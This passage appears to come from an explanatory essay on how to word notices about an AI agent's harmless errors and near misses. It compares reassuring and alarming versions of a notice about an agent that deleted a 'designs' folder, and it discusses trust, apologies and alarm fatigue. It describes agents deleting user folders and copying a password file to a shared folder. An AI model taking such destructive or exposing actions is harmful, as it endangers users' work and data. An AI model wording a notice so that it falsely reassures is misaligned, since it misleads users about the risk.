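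All the errors in the study were harmless, because Alice noticed each one and received a correct answer. Participants never compared them with errors that had done damage, and the study did not measure whether an apology changed how much they later relied on a chatbot. A user could prefer an explanation because it is informative, and then rightly trust the chatbot less.

One question in the study was about future trust, but it compared types of error rather than types of apology. Participants were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article (p = .0016) or the biased advice (p < .05). However, the three errors did not differ significantly in how angry participants expected to be or how ready they were to stop using the chatbot. A test of wording could therefore find an effect on trust but none on whether people keep using the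 chatbot, so it would need to measure both.

According to Ashktorab and colleagues' review of earlier research, people like a robot more and are more likely to use it again if it apologizes for an error. They also see it as more capable if it offers a plan for fixing the error as well. In Han and Ko's experiment on financial advice, an explanation may have left people more trusting than they were before the error. This suggests how wording could make an error reassuring even though the error itself is not. Users may think somebody has dealt with the problem when the explanation has only described it.

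An apology is also weak evidence of what an agent will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied apologies between language-model agents, separating the apology from whether the agent paid compensation, how it acted afterwards and how the other agent responded. It found that the apology alone was limited evidence that the agent would go on to cooperate. Those agents were dealing with each other rather than with a user, but the same caution applies when an agent apologizes to a user for deleting a folder, and the user can learn more from a change to the agent's permissions than from the apology.

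The closest evidence on possible harm comes from railways. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people in images of the track. Their ratings were lowest when it missed people standing right in front of the train, and were also lower when it missed people in more of the images.

Nobody was run over in this experiment, so participants were judging the misses by the harm they could have caused. This supports the idea that people think less of an AI when they can see how close its error came to disaster. But the position of a person on the track is a fact about the situation, so the experiment doesn't show that describing the same miss in more alarming terms would have the same effect. Participants rated the AI's performance, and they might have answered differently if asked whether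 to let it drive a train.

### Two notices about the deleted folder

The following notices give the same facts after the user in the folder example has restored the folder. The phrases in bold make each notice resilient or vulnerable.

Resilient version:

> **All your files are safe.** While tidying the project, the agent wrongly deleted the "designs" folder, but your backup worked. The backup was an hour old, and you have one that recent on about **one day in five**.

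Vulnerable version:

> **You almost lost the "designs" folder.** The agent deleted it by mistake while tidying the project. The latest backup **happened to be** an hour old, so you got everything back. On about **four days in five**, you have no backup that recent and **would have lost some of your work**.

| Resilient phrase | Vulnerable phrase | What the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| "All your files are safe" | "You almost lost" | Whether the reader first sees the good result or the possible loss |
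| "Your backup worked" | "happened to be" | Whether the credit goes to a system or to luck |
| "you lost nothing" | "some of your work would be gone" | Whether the notice describes the actual damage or the likely damage |
| "one day in five" | "four days in five" | Whether the same odds count the escapes or the losses |

A careful reader of the resilient notice could work out everything in the vulnerable one. If a recent backup exists on one day in five, work would be lost on the other four. But the reader has to infer this after learning that all the files are safe, and many people would probably stop reading there.

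The phrase "your backup worked" is the most misleading because it is true that the backup contained the files, but the phrase also suggests that the user has a dependable system. In fact, the user backs up irregularly and happened to have a copy this time. The phrase would be fair if the user had a program that saved a copy every few minutes.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied how an agent's near miss is described and then measured what users delegate, so predicting how people would respond to these notices means extrapolating from the hurricane, cruise and drilling experiments. Those experiments suggest that people who read the resilient notice would be less likely to make a backup before the next job than people who read the vulnerable one. They don't support a firm prediction about how either group would compare with users who never hear about the deletion,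 because both notices also reveal that the agent made a mistake.

The difference could also be smaller than in the hurricane studies, where the vulnerable version may have contained an extra fact. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* suggests that people would not all respond alike. Some users would take even the first notice as a warning.

A good test would add a plain notice, with the same facts but none of the phrases in bold, and a group that receives no notice. Comparing each wording with the plain notice would show whether the resilient wording reassures people, the vulnerable wording alarms them, or both. Comparing the plain notice with no notice would show the effect of learning about the error at all. Researchers should then record whether users make a backup, restrict the agent's permissions or stop delegating, since only the last means giving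 up the agent's help.

### When an alarming notice does more harm than good

A frightening notice might lead people to give up an agent that is still worth using. Suppose the "designs" folder would take five hours to rebuild. At the updated risk of 1.33%, the expected loss on each similar task is four minutes of work. If the agent saves the user half an hour per task, the user should keep delegating, even after nearly losing the folder. It is also worth making a backup first, since that takes perhaps a minute and removes most of the expected loss.

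The vulnerable notice above would be better if it ended with a suggestion, such as "Make a backup before the next job" or "Limit the agent to this project's folder". Without one, a worried user has no obvious response except to stop using the agent. Experienced users may work out tighter limits themselves, but others may need to be told how.

Kirshner's work on base-rate neglect gives another reason for caution. If people give too little weight to the general odds, a vivid account of the lost folder may replace false reassurance with false alarm. Including the odds lets readers check their reaction, though the work on optimism suggests they won't always do so.

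Another worry is that people will ignore alarming notices if they see too many of them. Dillon describes fairly encouraging evidence from a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year, as the earlier needless evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions.

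That was a single false alarm about something everyone knew to be dangerous. Users of agents may see dozens of messages a day about things that hardly ever matter. In Anthropic's test, paid coders refused a dangerous command less often after 50 or more requests for permission. Those requests were not reports of errors, but they resemble an agent's notices more than two hurricanes do.

Suppose an agent makes 40 harmless errors in a month. Thirty could never have done damage, a tested permission rule stops nine, and one is harmless only by luck. If the software sends an alarming notice after every error, 39 of the 40 will alarm the user needlessly, and the user may well stop reading them before the one that matters arrives. If it reserves the vulnerable wording for lucky escapes, the user gets one such notice that month.

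The reason no harm followed is therefore a better guide to the wording than the fact that an error occurred. The table shows one way software could choose the wording, using the five-hour folder and the chances of harm calculated earlier.

| Why no harm followed | Expected loss from a similar error | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Luck: a recent backup exists on one day in five | 4 hours | A vulnerable notice at once, with one precaution to take |
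| A permission rule with 51 successes and no failures | About 6 minutes | A line in a regular summary |
| A program saves a copy every few minutes | A few minutes' work, if the user notices in time | A plain notice that explains how to restore the folder |
| The user read the request and refused it | Depends on how carefully the user reads requests | None, because the user already knows |
| The folder held only temporary files | None | An entry in the log |

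Users should still be able to see a count of the errors that don't merit an alarm. One blocked deletion means little if the rule that blocked it is reliable, but 12 in a month, up from two the month before, would suggest that the agent has changed. As with the weak bonds on the space shuttle's tiles, counting attempts can reveal a problem before anything is lost.

Software would often have trouble sorting errors this way. It can look up the age of a backup, but it may have no record that a folder took five hours to make or that the user has another copy on a laptop. When the software can't determine whether luck was involved, a plain notice with the facts and a request to check is safer than either of the sample versions. A resilient notice would be the worst choice, because it would attribute the outcome to a safeguard that may not exist.

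Notices matter most for errors that users wouldn't otherwise see. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, fewer participants had encountered exposure of sensitive information than any other failure, perhaps partly because it leaves so little trace. If an agent copies a file of passwords to a shared folder and deletes the copy a minute later, before anyone has opened it, the user has nothing to restore and will count the job as a success unless the software reports what happened.
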